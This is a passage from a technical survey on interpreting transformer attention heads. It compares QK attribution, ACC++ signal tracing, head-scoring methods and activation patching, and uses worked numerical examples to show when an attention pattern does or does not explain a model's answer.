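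where $O_hV_h$ is the head's OV matrix and $A^h_{ts}$ is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The formula resembles the contribution of a source token to the logit difference, with a later feature in place of the direction that separates two names.

The target has to be in the next layer because the number of routes grows very quickly with each added layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one of them or skip the layer's attention, so three layers give 13³ = 2,197 routes, before counting the positions along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using features from the residual stream at every layer. However, the effects passing through MLPs are then no longer linear, so the resulting graph may apply only to one prompt.

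Neither calculation is an experiment. Together they suggest which heads to test and which features to change.

### Changing the features a head reads

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The largest terms in their attention scores suggested two overlapping rules, one for attending to any name and one for attending specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle.

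To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings and changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads computed their attention scores. This is a key patch limited to a few features, so any effect had to come through attention. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The experiment addresses both causal questions because it changes a proposed cause of the attention and measures the model's answer.

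The researchers had to steer roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect the difference comes from self-repair, in which later heads begin attending to "Sally" when the steered heads stop. Jermyn and colleagues found another reason to expect that one head would rarely be enough. In an 18-layer model, they trained features that could each use a mixture of heads, then restricted each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, so a single interpretable reason for attending may be spread over several heads.

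Kamath and colleagues also asked how the first "Sally" came to contain information about "Aunt". The responsible heads matched a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". This attribution suggests that the content of both words matters too, whereas an attention plot would suggest an ordinary previous-token head. The attribution doesn't show how the head would choose between several titles in a longer text, a choice that presumably requires information about position.

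Some attention scores have more than one independent cause. When the aunt was "Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", one pair of features matched "Mary" with a token that had followed "Mary". Another pair matched names of aunts and uncles in both the query and the key. The cross terms between these pairs were small, so removing one cause may leave the other in place.

#### Choosing an option

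The multiple-choice case asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A graph with frozen attention shows information about "B" reaching the answer but not why the model chose that letter. QK attribution showed that the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the option they read. Part of this response came from the constant bias in the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt. A feature for multiple-choice questions strengthened this tendency.

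Kamath and colleagues weakened the key-side "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and, in other runs, also added them to option A or C. They report that the changes in the model's answer supported the proposed mechanism. Each edited span ran from the start of one answer's text to the start of the next, so it included the next option's letter. The test therefore doesn't show whether the heads read the feature from the year or from another token in the span.

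The explanation also covers why the heads preferred option B once the model had marked it as correct, but not how the model recognized the right year. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but much of the information arriving from other tokens was in the part of the vectors that the autoencoders couldn't reconstruct.

#### Checking a statement

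In the yes-or-no case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, the important features at the color received input from rather similar features at "banana". The prompts differed more clearly in which heads carried this input. Kamath and colleagues distinguish concordance heads, which attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit, from discordance heads, which attend there when they don't.

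In the score terms, the yellow and banana features raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while red and banana did the opposite. On the yellow prompt, the researchers then weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No".

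Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer. One head's output can therefore be sufficient when made strong enough, but this doesn't show that the model normally depends on that head. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, so failing any one of them is enough to make it wrong.

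The same heads responded in the expected way to "18+5=23" and to the false "18+6=23". Features for numbers five apart interacted with the feature for 5 or 6. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum and then compared it with 23. The evidence for these sums consists of attention patterns and score terms, so it helps explain what causes the attention but not what effect the attention has.

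### A large term may explain nothing

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a score doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because each token competes with all the others in the softmax. An invented head that can attend to only two tokens shows the problem:

| Part of the score | "1945" | "1776" |
|---|---|---|
| Query bias with key bias | 6 | 6 |
| "Multiple choice" with "correct answer" | 3 | 0 |
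| Total | 9 | 6 |

The scores differ by 3, so "1945" gets 95% of the attention. Removing the smaller term from the score for "1945" makes the two scores equal and lowers its weight to 50%. An analyst who sorted the terms by size would put the bias term first, because it supplies two-thirds of the score, but removing it lowers both tokens' scores by 6 and leaves the attention unchanged.

QK attribution can also produce the numbers for "1776", including negative terms that push attention away from a token, so the analyst has the information needed to compare the two. But Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the terms at other tokens that matter to the competition for attention. In a long text, the analyst has to search a separate list of feature pairs for every possible source.

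### Signals from the head's own weights

Another group of methods uses no trained features. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each head's QK matrix by singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top,\qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

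Each part pairs one direction in the destination, $u_k$, with one direction in the source, $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. Franco and Crovella found that when a head attended strongly to one token, a few pairs, often only two or three, usually supplied almost the whole score.

The number of pairs each head uses fits its role in the indirect-object circuit. The previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one pair, while the S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as we would expect if detecting a duplicate requires comparing whole tokens.

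Looking only at these directions also made it easier to find which earlier heads sent the signal. When Franco and Crovella compared name mover 9.9's input with everything earlier heads had written, many heads seemed relevant. In the few directions that mattered to 9.9's score, 8.6 stood out, along with 7.3 and 7.9. These are three of the four S-inhibition heads, but 7.3 is the weakest of the four, so a head whose signal stands out doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the answer.

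#### From scores to attention weights

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this into a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). It looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions, without which the head would not have attended to the token. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella explain that they kept the calculation linear by replacing the attention weight with relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of all the other tokens.

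This corrects the problem with the two-token head, since adding 6 to every score leaves relative attention unchanged. But averaging the competing tokens' scores can hide a strong competitor. Suppose a token scores 4 and has nine competitors. If one of them also scores 4 and the rest score 0, the token's relative attention is 3.56 and its weight is 0.47. If all nine score 0.44, its relative attention is still 3.56, but its weight is 0.80.

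Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced this approximation with the actual attention weight. Their method, ACC++, works as follows for one head, one destination and one source:

1. Write the residual-stream vector as the sum of what every earlier component added to it.
2. Project each component's output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
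3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every token that the head could attend to.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the chosen token's attention weight.
5. Remove them in that order, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The method treats the destination and source sides separately. On the source side, it removes a component's signal from all the competing tokens, not just the chosen one.

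The ranking uses integrated gradients, which multiply all the scores by a factor $t$ that rises from 0 to 1 and add up each candidate's effect along the way. If candidate $m$ adds $C_{mj}$ to the score of token $j$, its effect on the attention to token $s$ is

$$\text{IG}_m = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{ms} - \sum_j C_{mj}\,p_j(t)\Big)dt$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight of token $j$ at that stage. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the chosen token with the weighted average of what it adds to all of them. In the two-token example, the bias term adds 6 to both, so its effect is exactly zero. The other term gets the whole increase in attention from 50% to 95%.

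The threshold is $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. With $k = 2.5$, it is about 0.18 at the end of the 14-token prompt about Mary and John, but 0.5 at the fifth token. Franco and colleagues chose this range for $k$ because the distribution of attention weights bends there in the models they tested. They acknowledge that the rule may not suit other data. Lower values of $k$ produce larger graphs.

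To trace a circuit, ACC++ starts with components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head among them, it finds the signals that make the head attend where it does, then repeats this step for the earlier heads that supplied those signals. In tests on three tasks, its graphs had fewer nodes and edges on average than those from ACC, and most signals used only one singular direction.

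A smaller graph is easier to read but may leave out signals that matter. Suppose nine of ten tokens have a score of 0, and three signals each add 1 to the tenth token's score, raising it from 0 to 3. The tenth token's attention weight is then 0.69. If the search stops once the weight falls below 0.25, it stops after removing two of the signals, which lowers the weight to 0.23. The third signal doesn't appear in the explanation, although it contributed as much as the others. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so a path ends there even if the MLP's output depended on an earlier head.

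#### What the signals mean

Franco and colleagues used language models to describe the signals. For each signal, one model read the 40 passages in which it was strongest and wrote a short description. A different model then judged whether the description fitted each of 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the description fitted the strong passages significantly more often than the random ones. Franco and colleagues ran the procedure on about 51,000 signals from three models and report that a substantial fraction were interpretable.

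This standard separates a pattern from noise, but a description can meet it without being accurate. A description that fitted 10 of the strong passages and 2 of the random ones would have a p-value of 0.007 and would probably pass, even though it missed half of the strong passages. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive, not conclusive.

### Different prompts, different circuits

Because ACC++ traces one prompt at a time, it can show variation that an average over prompts would hide. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect-object prompts using 15 wordings and both orders of the names. They traced every prompt the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by how many connections and singular directions they shared.

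GPT-2 small's circuits split into two groups according to whether the indirect object came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the wording mattered more than the order. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not divide cleanly by order or wording.

The two groups in GPT-2 use many of the same heads. They differ most clearly in the signals those heads receive. Name mover 9.9 appears in the representative circuit of each group, but the signals that drive its queries point in partly opposite directions in the two groups. Head 5.9 receives nearly the same signals in both.

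The ACC++ trace's explanation for one name order fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding of a position signal. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the researchers' language model described as marking the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the match leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". Wang and colleagues' test did not show whether the position signal encodes distance or the order of the names, and the trace is some evidence for order.

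When the names are reversed, the answer comes first rather than second, and the trace contains vaguer signals, such as one for tokens in parallel structures. The account is therefore less satisfying for half the prompts. A stronger language model wrote the descriptions in this comparison, and the researchers did not run the scoring procedure on them at scale.

Some signals that help a head attend to a name are present whichever order the names come in. In a prompt about Justin and Daniel, several MLPs mark "Justin" as a proper noun, which helps heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend to it. "Daniel" is a proper noun too, so the signal helps explain why the heads attend to a name, but not why they prefer "Justin". Patching between prompts with different names would miss this signal, because both prompts contain proper nouns.

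Whether GPT-2 has one indirect-object circuit or two therefore depends partly on what counts as a circuit. The traces formed less distinct clusters when grouped by heads alone than when grouped by heads and singular directions. The stopping rule could also exaggerate differences, since a small change in the prompt can change which of several similar signals ACC++ removes first. That less easily explains the partly opposite signals at head 9.9, which suggest that the same head can do the same job in response to different signals.

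Franco and colleagues also found a mix of shared heads and different signals across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

### Does this replace patching?

ACC++ finds a circuit from a single forward pass, without a counterfactual prompt or activation patching. This helps when a good counterfactual is hard to write. The 2024 version relied partly on patching, because Franco and Crovella started their trace from the three name movers that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. ACC++ instead chooses its starting points by their direct effects on the logits.

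However, "causal" in ACC++ refers to effects on an attention weight. Removing a signal from the head's input and recalculating the softmax shows what that weight would have been without the signal, but doesn't show what the model would have answered.

In the invented head that gives "When" 90% of its attention, the edge to "When" supplies only 0.045 of the head's 0.765 contribution to the logit difference. ACC++ could explain that edge, but it would not explain the edge to "Mary", whose 8% of the attention is below the threshold of 0.18. If the trace excluded attention to the first token, as the 2024 version did, it would explain nothing about this head.

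ACC++ also removes each signal completely, so it has the same problem as zero ablation. If the head needs a constant signal to attend normally, removing that signal would lower the attention weight even though it doesn't distinguish "Mary" from "John".

Franco and colleagues therefore tested the signals' effect on the answer separately. Removing or strengthening the selected signals substantially changed performance on the indirect-object task in all three models, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. The interventions barely changed the length or direction of the residual-stream vectors, so the results probably don't come from pushing the model into an abnormal state.

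In 2024, Franco and Crovella ran the same kind of test on single connections in GPT-2 small. They changed a signal either in the sender's output, where any later head could read it, or only in the input to one receiving head. Removing a signal usually lowered the logit difference, and doubling it usually raised the difference. For two early heads, 0.9 and 0.11, removing the signals had a clear effect when it applied to all later heads, but a smaller effect when it applied only to the receiving heads in the trace. This suggests that the model had other routes for the same information, which the attention weight of a single head would not show.

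These tests support the claim that many of the signals affect the answer. But the tests themselves intervene on activations, so they don't show that an analyst can do without interventions. ACC++ can replace patching to search for candidate signals, but the evidence that those signals affect the answer still comes from changing something and measuring the output.

Agreement with earlier circuits is weaker evidence. Of the heads that appeared most often in the 2024 trace, 52% belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and they made up 69% of that circuit's heads. ACC++ matched reference circuits for three tasks about as well as ACC and several patching-based methods did. But a matching list of heads doesn't confirm the signals between them. The reference circuits also describe whole tasks, so correctly tracing a difference between two prompts could lower the score.

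A direct test has to follow the signal into the attention pattern and from there to the answer. An analyst could compare four runs, shown here with invented results:

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 |
| Signal removed only from the head's query | 2.6 |
| Signal removed from the sender's output | 1.9 |
| The same, with the head's attention pattern held at its original values | 2.9 |

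Removing the signal from one head's query lowers the logit difference by 0.9, and it can do so only by changing where the head attends. Removing the signal from every component that reads it lowers the logit difference by 1.6. Restoring the head's original attention pattern then recovers 1.0 of that loss, so much of the signal's effect depends on where this head attends, and the rest comes through other paths. The two estimates of the effect through this head's attention, 0.9 and 1.0, needn't match exactly because later heads may respond differently in each run.

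For head 9.9, we would test the signal that seems to mark the second item in a pair. Replacing it with its value from a prompt where the names are in the other order would avoid the problems of setting it to zero. If the explanation is right, the head should attend less to "Kelly" and the logit difference should fall, while the same change along a random direction should have little effect.

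## When reading attention is enough

Patching every head in a large model takes a lot of computation, so many researchers score the heads by their attention patterns and ablate only the highest-scoring ones. These ablations also test whether a head's attention pattern predicts its importance, and the results are mixed. Some of the high-scoring heads were essential, while removing others did no more harm than removing heads at random.

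### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, scored heads on repeated random text by how much they attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. In models with more than one layer, high-scoring heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which was the measure of this ability, rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4.

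Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which lets even a one-layer model form induction heads. One-layer models then showed the improvement they otherwise lacked. They also removed individual heads from small trained models. In the small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They had no ablations for their largest models.

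Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran such ablations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task and asked for the answer to an eleventh. They compared induction heads, chosen by their attention patterns, with function-vector heads, chosen by a causal test. For the test, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer taught the task, inserted a head's average output from correct prompts, and measured how much more likely this made the right answer.

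The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy, but when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, it did about as little harm as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did considerable damage. Some heads with high attention scores were therefore important, but apparently not because of their induction behavior.

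The function-vector heads had an advantage in this comparison because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on similar tasks, although they selected the heads on 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others. That advantage can't explain why the remaining induction heads did no better than random ones.

The older finding holds up better on its own measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models got larger. Induction scores are therefore some evidence of how a model uses a long text, but much weaker evidence of how a large model learns a task from examples.

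A head's score can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler behavior helps the model learn the more complex one, but they also consider that these heads may do both.

### Retrieval heads

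*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) scored attention heads using a test in which a model has to find a short sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, a head gets credit when the model is copying a token from the needle and the head attends most strongly to that token. Masking the top-scoring heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B made the model much worse at the test and led it to invent answers, while masking random other heads had no such effect.

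Attention was a good guide here, but copying is the easiest case for it, because the token the head reads is also the token the model has to write. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* re-tested the score on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose answers depend on the meaning of the needle. A head may have to read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the name of a person in the text. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after removing 50 heads. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct one.

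| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0.401 |
| Attention to the copied token, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Attention to the copied token, scored on literal copying | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle, compared with the rest of the text | 0.148 |
| The same comparison, using what the head writes toward the answer | 0.000 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Much of the original method's weakness came from requiring the attended token to match the output. Dropping that requirement and comparing attention to the needle with attention to the rest of the text lowered the score to 0.148, without using any information about what the heads write.

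Adding the OV circuit made the choice of heads more reliable and helped further on this model, but it didn't improve results on every model. The last two methods did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, removing the 20 heads with the highest attention scores did more damage, leaving a ROUGE-L of 0.118 compared with 0.369.

The experiment replaced each head's query with an average one, so the head no longer attended according to the prompt but could still read and write as before. The result is therefore evidence that where these 50 heads collectively attend affects the model's behavior, but it provides little information about any one head. On Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten heads with the highest logit-contribution scores were also among the top ten in a separate patching test.

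*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the gap between reading and writing in four models that process images. Each prompt asked about the one image that contained, say, a zebra, and the researchers measured how much attention each head gave to each image from the last token of "zebra". The best head in each model ranked the right image first in 87 to 92% of cases, compared with 18% by chance. On a different benchmark with ten images per question, one head, at the same location in all four models, ranked the right image first in 79 to 84% of cases. CLIP, a separate model widely used to match images with text, reached 57% on the same examples.

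The attention pattern is enough to show that this head's attention picks out the right image, so that claim needs no patching. It doesn't show that the model uses the head to answer. Park and colleagues trained a small network on each head's output to see whether it could identify the right image. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads by attention were also in the top 100 by this test. Removing the heads on both lists did the most consistent damage, while the effect of removing heads on only one list was harder to distinguish from that of removing random heads.

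### Correct-letter heads

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used attention after they had measured the heads' effects. They studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. Using 128 prompts, they calculated how much each head and MLP directly raised the logit of the correct letter above the average logit of the four letters. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect.

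Lieberum and colleagues used attention patterns to sort the heads only after this step. They called heads that attended from the final token to the correct letter "correct-letter heads." Patching all 45 components together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

Patching the components one at a time gave less clear results. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. Head 18 in layer 24 had an unusually large total effect because it moves information from the text of the correct answer to the final token, where that information helps form the queries of the correct-letter heads. An analyst looking only for attention to the correct letter would have missed this head.

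On ordinary questions, a feature like "the Nth item in a list" explained the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads fairly well. When the options were labeled with random letters instead of A to D, it explained only part of the heads' behavior.

### Gather and aggregate heads

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tested two kinds of heads with similarly clear attention patterns. They trained 12-layer transformers on transcripts of speech to and by children. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so the models had to learn that "horse" in the scene makes "horse" more likely in speech.

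A gather head collects information at the scene token, and an aggregate head carries it from there to the position that predicts the spoken word. To find them, Wu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which they call saliency. A head qualified if at least 30% of its saliency was on the relevant connection. They then set the qualifying heads' outputs to zero and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads from each layer. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the right word's probability, so higher is worse. These are the results after 20,000 training steps:

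| Heads removed | Average number | Surprisal | Surprisal with random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.77 | |
| Gather heads | 5.76 | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate heads | 6.71 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

Removing the aggregate heads clearly hurt prediction, but removing the gather heads did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gather heads had little to add because the prompts were so simple that the scene word alone was enough for prediction.

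The test used saliency rather than raw attention. Saliency includes an estimate of each attention weight's effect on the loss, but it still failed to predict which group mattered. One reason may be that the 30% threshold applies to each head's own total, so a head with very little effect on anything can still qualify.

The image version of the experiment shows that the same pattern can mean different things at different stages of training. After 20,000 steps, an average of 32 heads passed a stricter threshold of 70%. Removing them gave a surprisal of 9.96, almost the same as the 9.95 from removing random heads. After 300,000 steps, 34 heads passed, and removing them gave 8.96, compared with 8.11 for random heads. The intact model's surprisal was 7.69 at that point, so about a third of the increase would have come from removing 34 random heads.

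### Heads with the same pattern on both prompts

Some analysts look for important heads by comparing attention patterns on two prompts and keeping the heads whose patterns change. This works for a head that attends to a name only when it is repeated, but misses a previous-token head, which attends to the preceding token on any text.

A head whose attention pattern stays the same across inputs can still be essential, because its values can change. In the indirect-object circuit, heads 2.2 and 4.11 record at "went" that the previous word was "John". If another name replaces "John", these heads attend as before but write something different, and the induction heads no longer find a match.

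Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, distinguish heads that are sensitive to the context from heads that are critical to the task, and give previous-token heads as an example of heads that are critical but not sensitive. They wanted to narrow the search for a circuit before using path patching. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a score based on differences between two prompts kept 16 of the 21 heads that path patching had found. Adding heads chosen by a second score, which used only the normal prompts, raised this to 19 but brought the combined set to 54 heads. The first score compares activations, not attention patterns, so it can detect a change in values. Comparing patterns alone would probably miss more heads.

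### Generalising from one task

Even when a head's pattern and its effect agree on one task, the head may do something else on other text. In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier research had linked to line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of how long a line is. On a broad sample of text, the same head also connected the parts of long words that the tokenizer had split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776" in 1776.

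The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviors, which is evidence that the behaviors are also distinct inside the model. An analyst who had studied only line breaks would have described the head accurately but very incompletely.

Luger and colleagues also found that the year behavior was narrower than it looked. When they tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and QK attribution had both suggested that it responds to all years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits in the same way.

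A head can also seem more specialized than it is. None of the examples that most activated the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions were multiple-choice questions. In the cases that Luger and colleagues examined, it copied content that the model had marked as relevant, including in dialogue and in judgments about sentiment. They think this may be a single general behavior, but they can't describe it precisely enough to test.

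A rule can fit a narrow test almost perfectly and still explain ordinary text poorly. To test the head behind the Zambia example, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But some of the examples from ordinary text had no odd one out, and others were not about places.

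Standard head scores have the same limitation. A common induction score counts only attention that follows an exact repetition. One head in Haiku attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently matching the vowel sound, and then copies as an ordinary induction head would. A head with a low score may therefore still perform a looser kind of induction.

### Readings that include what a head writes

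Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, automated a richer kind of reading. They start at the model's final vector and work backward, keeping only the connections that contribute enough to each sum. For attention, a contribution is the weight multiplied by the vector that the head writes from a source. If a vector $y$ is the sum of several contributions $z_j$, the importance of each one is its share of

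$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A contribution is important if it is close to the total.

The method needs one forward pass and no second prompt. On a batch of 50 indirect-object examples, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching. The heads in its routes were mostly from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, plus some others active on almost every prompt.

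Being close to the total is not the same as affecting the answer, however. Suppose three contributions are (6, 0), (6, 4) and (−2, −3), and only the second number affects the choice between two names. The total is (10, 1):

| Contribution | Proximity | Importance | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6 | 60% | 0 |
| (6, 4) | 4 | 40% | +4 |
| (−2, −3) | 0 | 0% | −3 |

The method assigns the highest importance to a contribution that has no effect on the choice, and zero importance to one that cancels most of the useful signal. It also treats attention weights as fixed, so it traces what the heads moved but not what made them attend where they did.

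Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because it depends on the second prompt. In their example, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The original patching study replaced the starting year with one ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important on both prompts, which makes sense because the model still has to find a later year. With a year ending in 00, the task-specific heads became less important.

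This shows that Ferrando and Voita's own comparison depends on the second prompt, but it is weaker evidence against patching. A head can be equally important in both runs and carry "later than 32" in one and "later than 01" in the other. Subtracting one importance from the other then gives zero, even though swapping the head's output changes the answer. The same problem affects previous-token heads, which Ferrando and Voita found important on both indirect-object prompts and therefore not specific to the task. But patching shows that what these heads write helps the model choose between the names.

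Information flow routes are good for finding candidates quickly, especially on text with no natural second prompt. They don't replace testing whether a candidate affects a particular answer.

### When patterns are sparse

Attention patterns should be easier to interpret when a model has few heads and each attends to few tokens. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 models, each with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. The input consisted of groups of three symbols, one of which determined how likely the other two were, and the models had to predict the next symbol.

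In each of the 45 models, one layer developed a concentrated attention pattern and the other a diffuse one. The concentrated layer was the first in 31 models and the second in the other 14. Mohammadpour and Franke then replaced a layer's attention output at the last position with its value from another sequence. Patching the concentrated layer moved the model's output a large part of the way to that of the other sequence, and patching the diffuse layer as well added nothing. The attention patterns were therefore enough to identify which layer affected the output in every model.

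The attention pattern depended only on position, not on which symbols appeared, so you couldn't tell from it what the layer does. The useful information was in the symbols' vectors, which the head averaged. A further 0.469 of the difference between the two sequences passed through the skip connection, the direct path around the attention layer, which doesn't appear in an attention plot.

These models developed concentrated attention without being trained to do so. Training a model to use fewer attention connections would give an analyst fewer routes to check, and sparse weights could make it easier to see what a head writes. Neither change would guarantee that an attended token still holds its own content or that no other head can do the same job.

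### What a reliable reading requires

We can work out how concentrated a pattern has to be. Take a head at the final position that gives a source $s$ the weight $1 - \varepsilon$. Let $p_j$ be the amount the head would add to the logit difference if it attended only to token $j$, and suppose that no other token's $p_j$ is larger than $P$ in size. The head's direct contribution then differs from $(1 - \varepsilon)\,p_s$ by at most $\varepsilon P$. The attended token is certain to determine the sign if

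$$(1-\varepsilon)\,|p_s| > \varepsilon P, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{|p_s|}{|p_s| + P}$$

If the attended token and its strongest competitor both have projections of size 12, any weight above 50% is enough. The invented head from earlier gives 90% of its attention to "When", which has a projection of 0.05. "When" would need more than 99.6% to be certain to outweigh the names. An analyst therefore can't judge whether a pattern is concentrated enough without knowing what the OV circuit does.

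The source also has to hold its own content. Write its vector as $x_s = e_s + m_s$, where $e_s$ comes from the token itself and $m_s$ from what earlier heads moved there. With $u$ as the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors,

$$p_s = u\cdot(W_{OV}\,e_s) + u\cdot(W_{OV}\,m_s)$$

A head's input at each position can be split into a part that comes from the token at that position and a part that earlier heads moved there from other positions. Only the first part supports a claim about the token shown in the attention plot. The second part is exactly zero in the first layer, because there are no earlier heads. In later layers the split is only approximate, because MLPs mix the two parts.

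The analyst also needs to know how the head's output reaches the answer. A head at the final position contributes directly to the logits, and the formula above covers that route. If the output passes through a later head's values, the analyst also needs that head's attention weight and OV matrix. If the output affects a later head's query or key, it passes through a softmax, so multiplying weights along the route no longer gives the effect.

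The last condition is that no other component compensates for the head's removal. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the backup name movers do compensate. The earlier conditions are enough to claim that the head carried the information in the original run, but claiming that the model needed the head requires this one as well. An attention plot can't show whether other heads would compensate.

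All of these conditions can hold in a one-layer model without MLPs. Every source contains only its own token and position, every head writes straight to the output, and no later head can respond. If the final normalisation is held fixed, the patterns and OV matrices give each head's effect exactly. In GPT-2 small, no head meets both conditions, because only the first-layer heads are certain to read unmixed tokens and only the last-layer heads have no later heads to compensate for them.

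### Matching the test to the claim

Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention to form hypotheses and intervention to test them. How much testing a head needs depends on what the analyst wants to claim:

| Claim | What to read | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The head may matter here (a hypothesis) | Its attention pattern | Nothing yet |
| The head attends to X whenever Y occurs | Patterns on many kinds of text | Change one part of the input at a time |
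| Information went from this token to the answer through this head (a route) | The pattern, what the head writes and what the source holds | Patch the source's value, then the path |
| The model needs this head (a necessary component) | No reading is enough | Remove the head alone and with likely backups |

In practice, the steps are:

1. Decide which claim to make. If it concerns only where the head attends, measure that on new examples and stop there.
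2. For a claim about a route, calculate what the head writes from each source and apply the inequality above. If the attended token fails, look at the tokens with less attention.
3. Find out whether earlier heads moved information to the source. If they did, trace it back before naming the token as the origin.
4. Keep the pattern fixed and replace the value at the source with one from a prompt that has different content there. If the head acts through later heads, patch only the path to them.
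5. For a claim about necessity, replace the head's output and compare the damage with that from random heads in the same layer. Then repeat the test with any heads that seem to do the same job.
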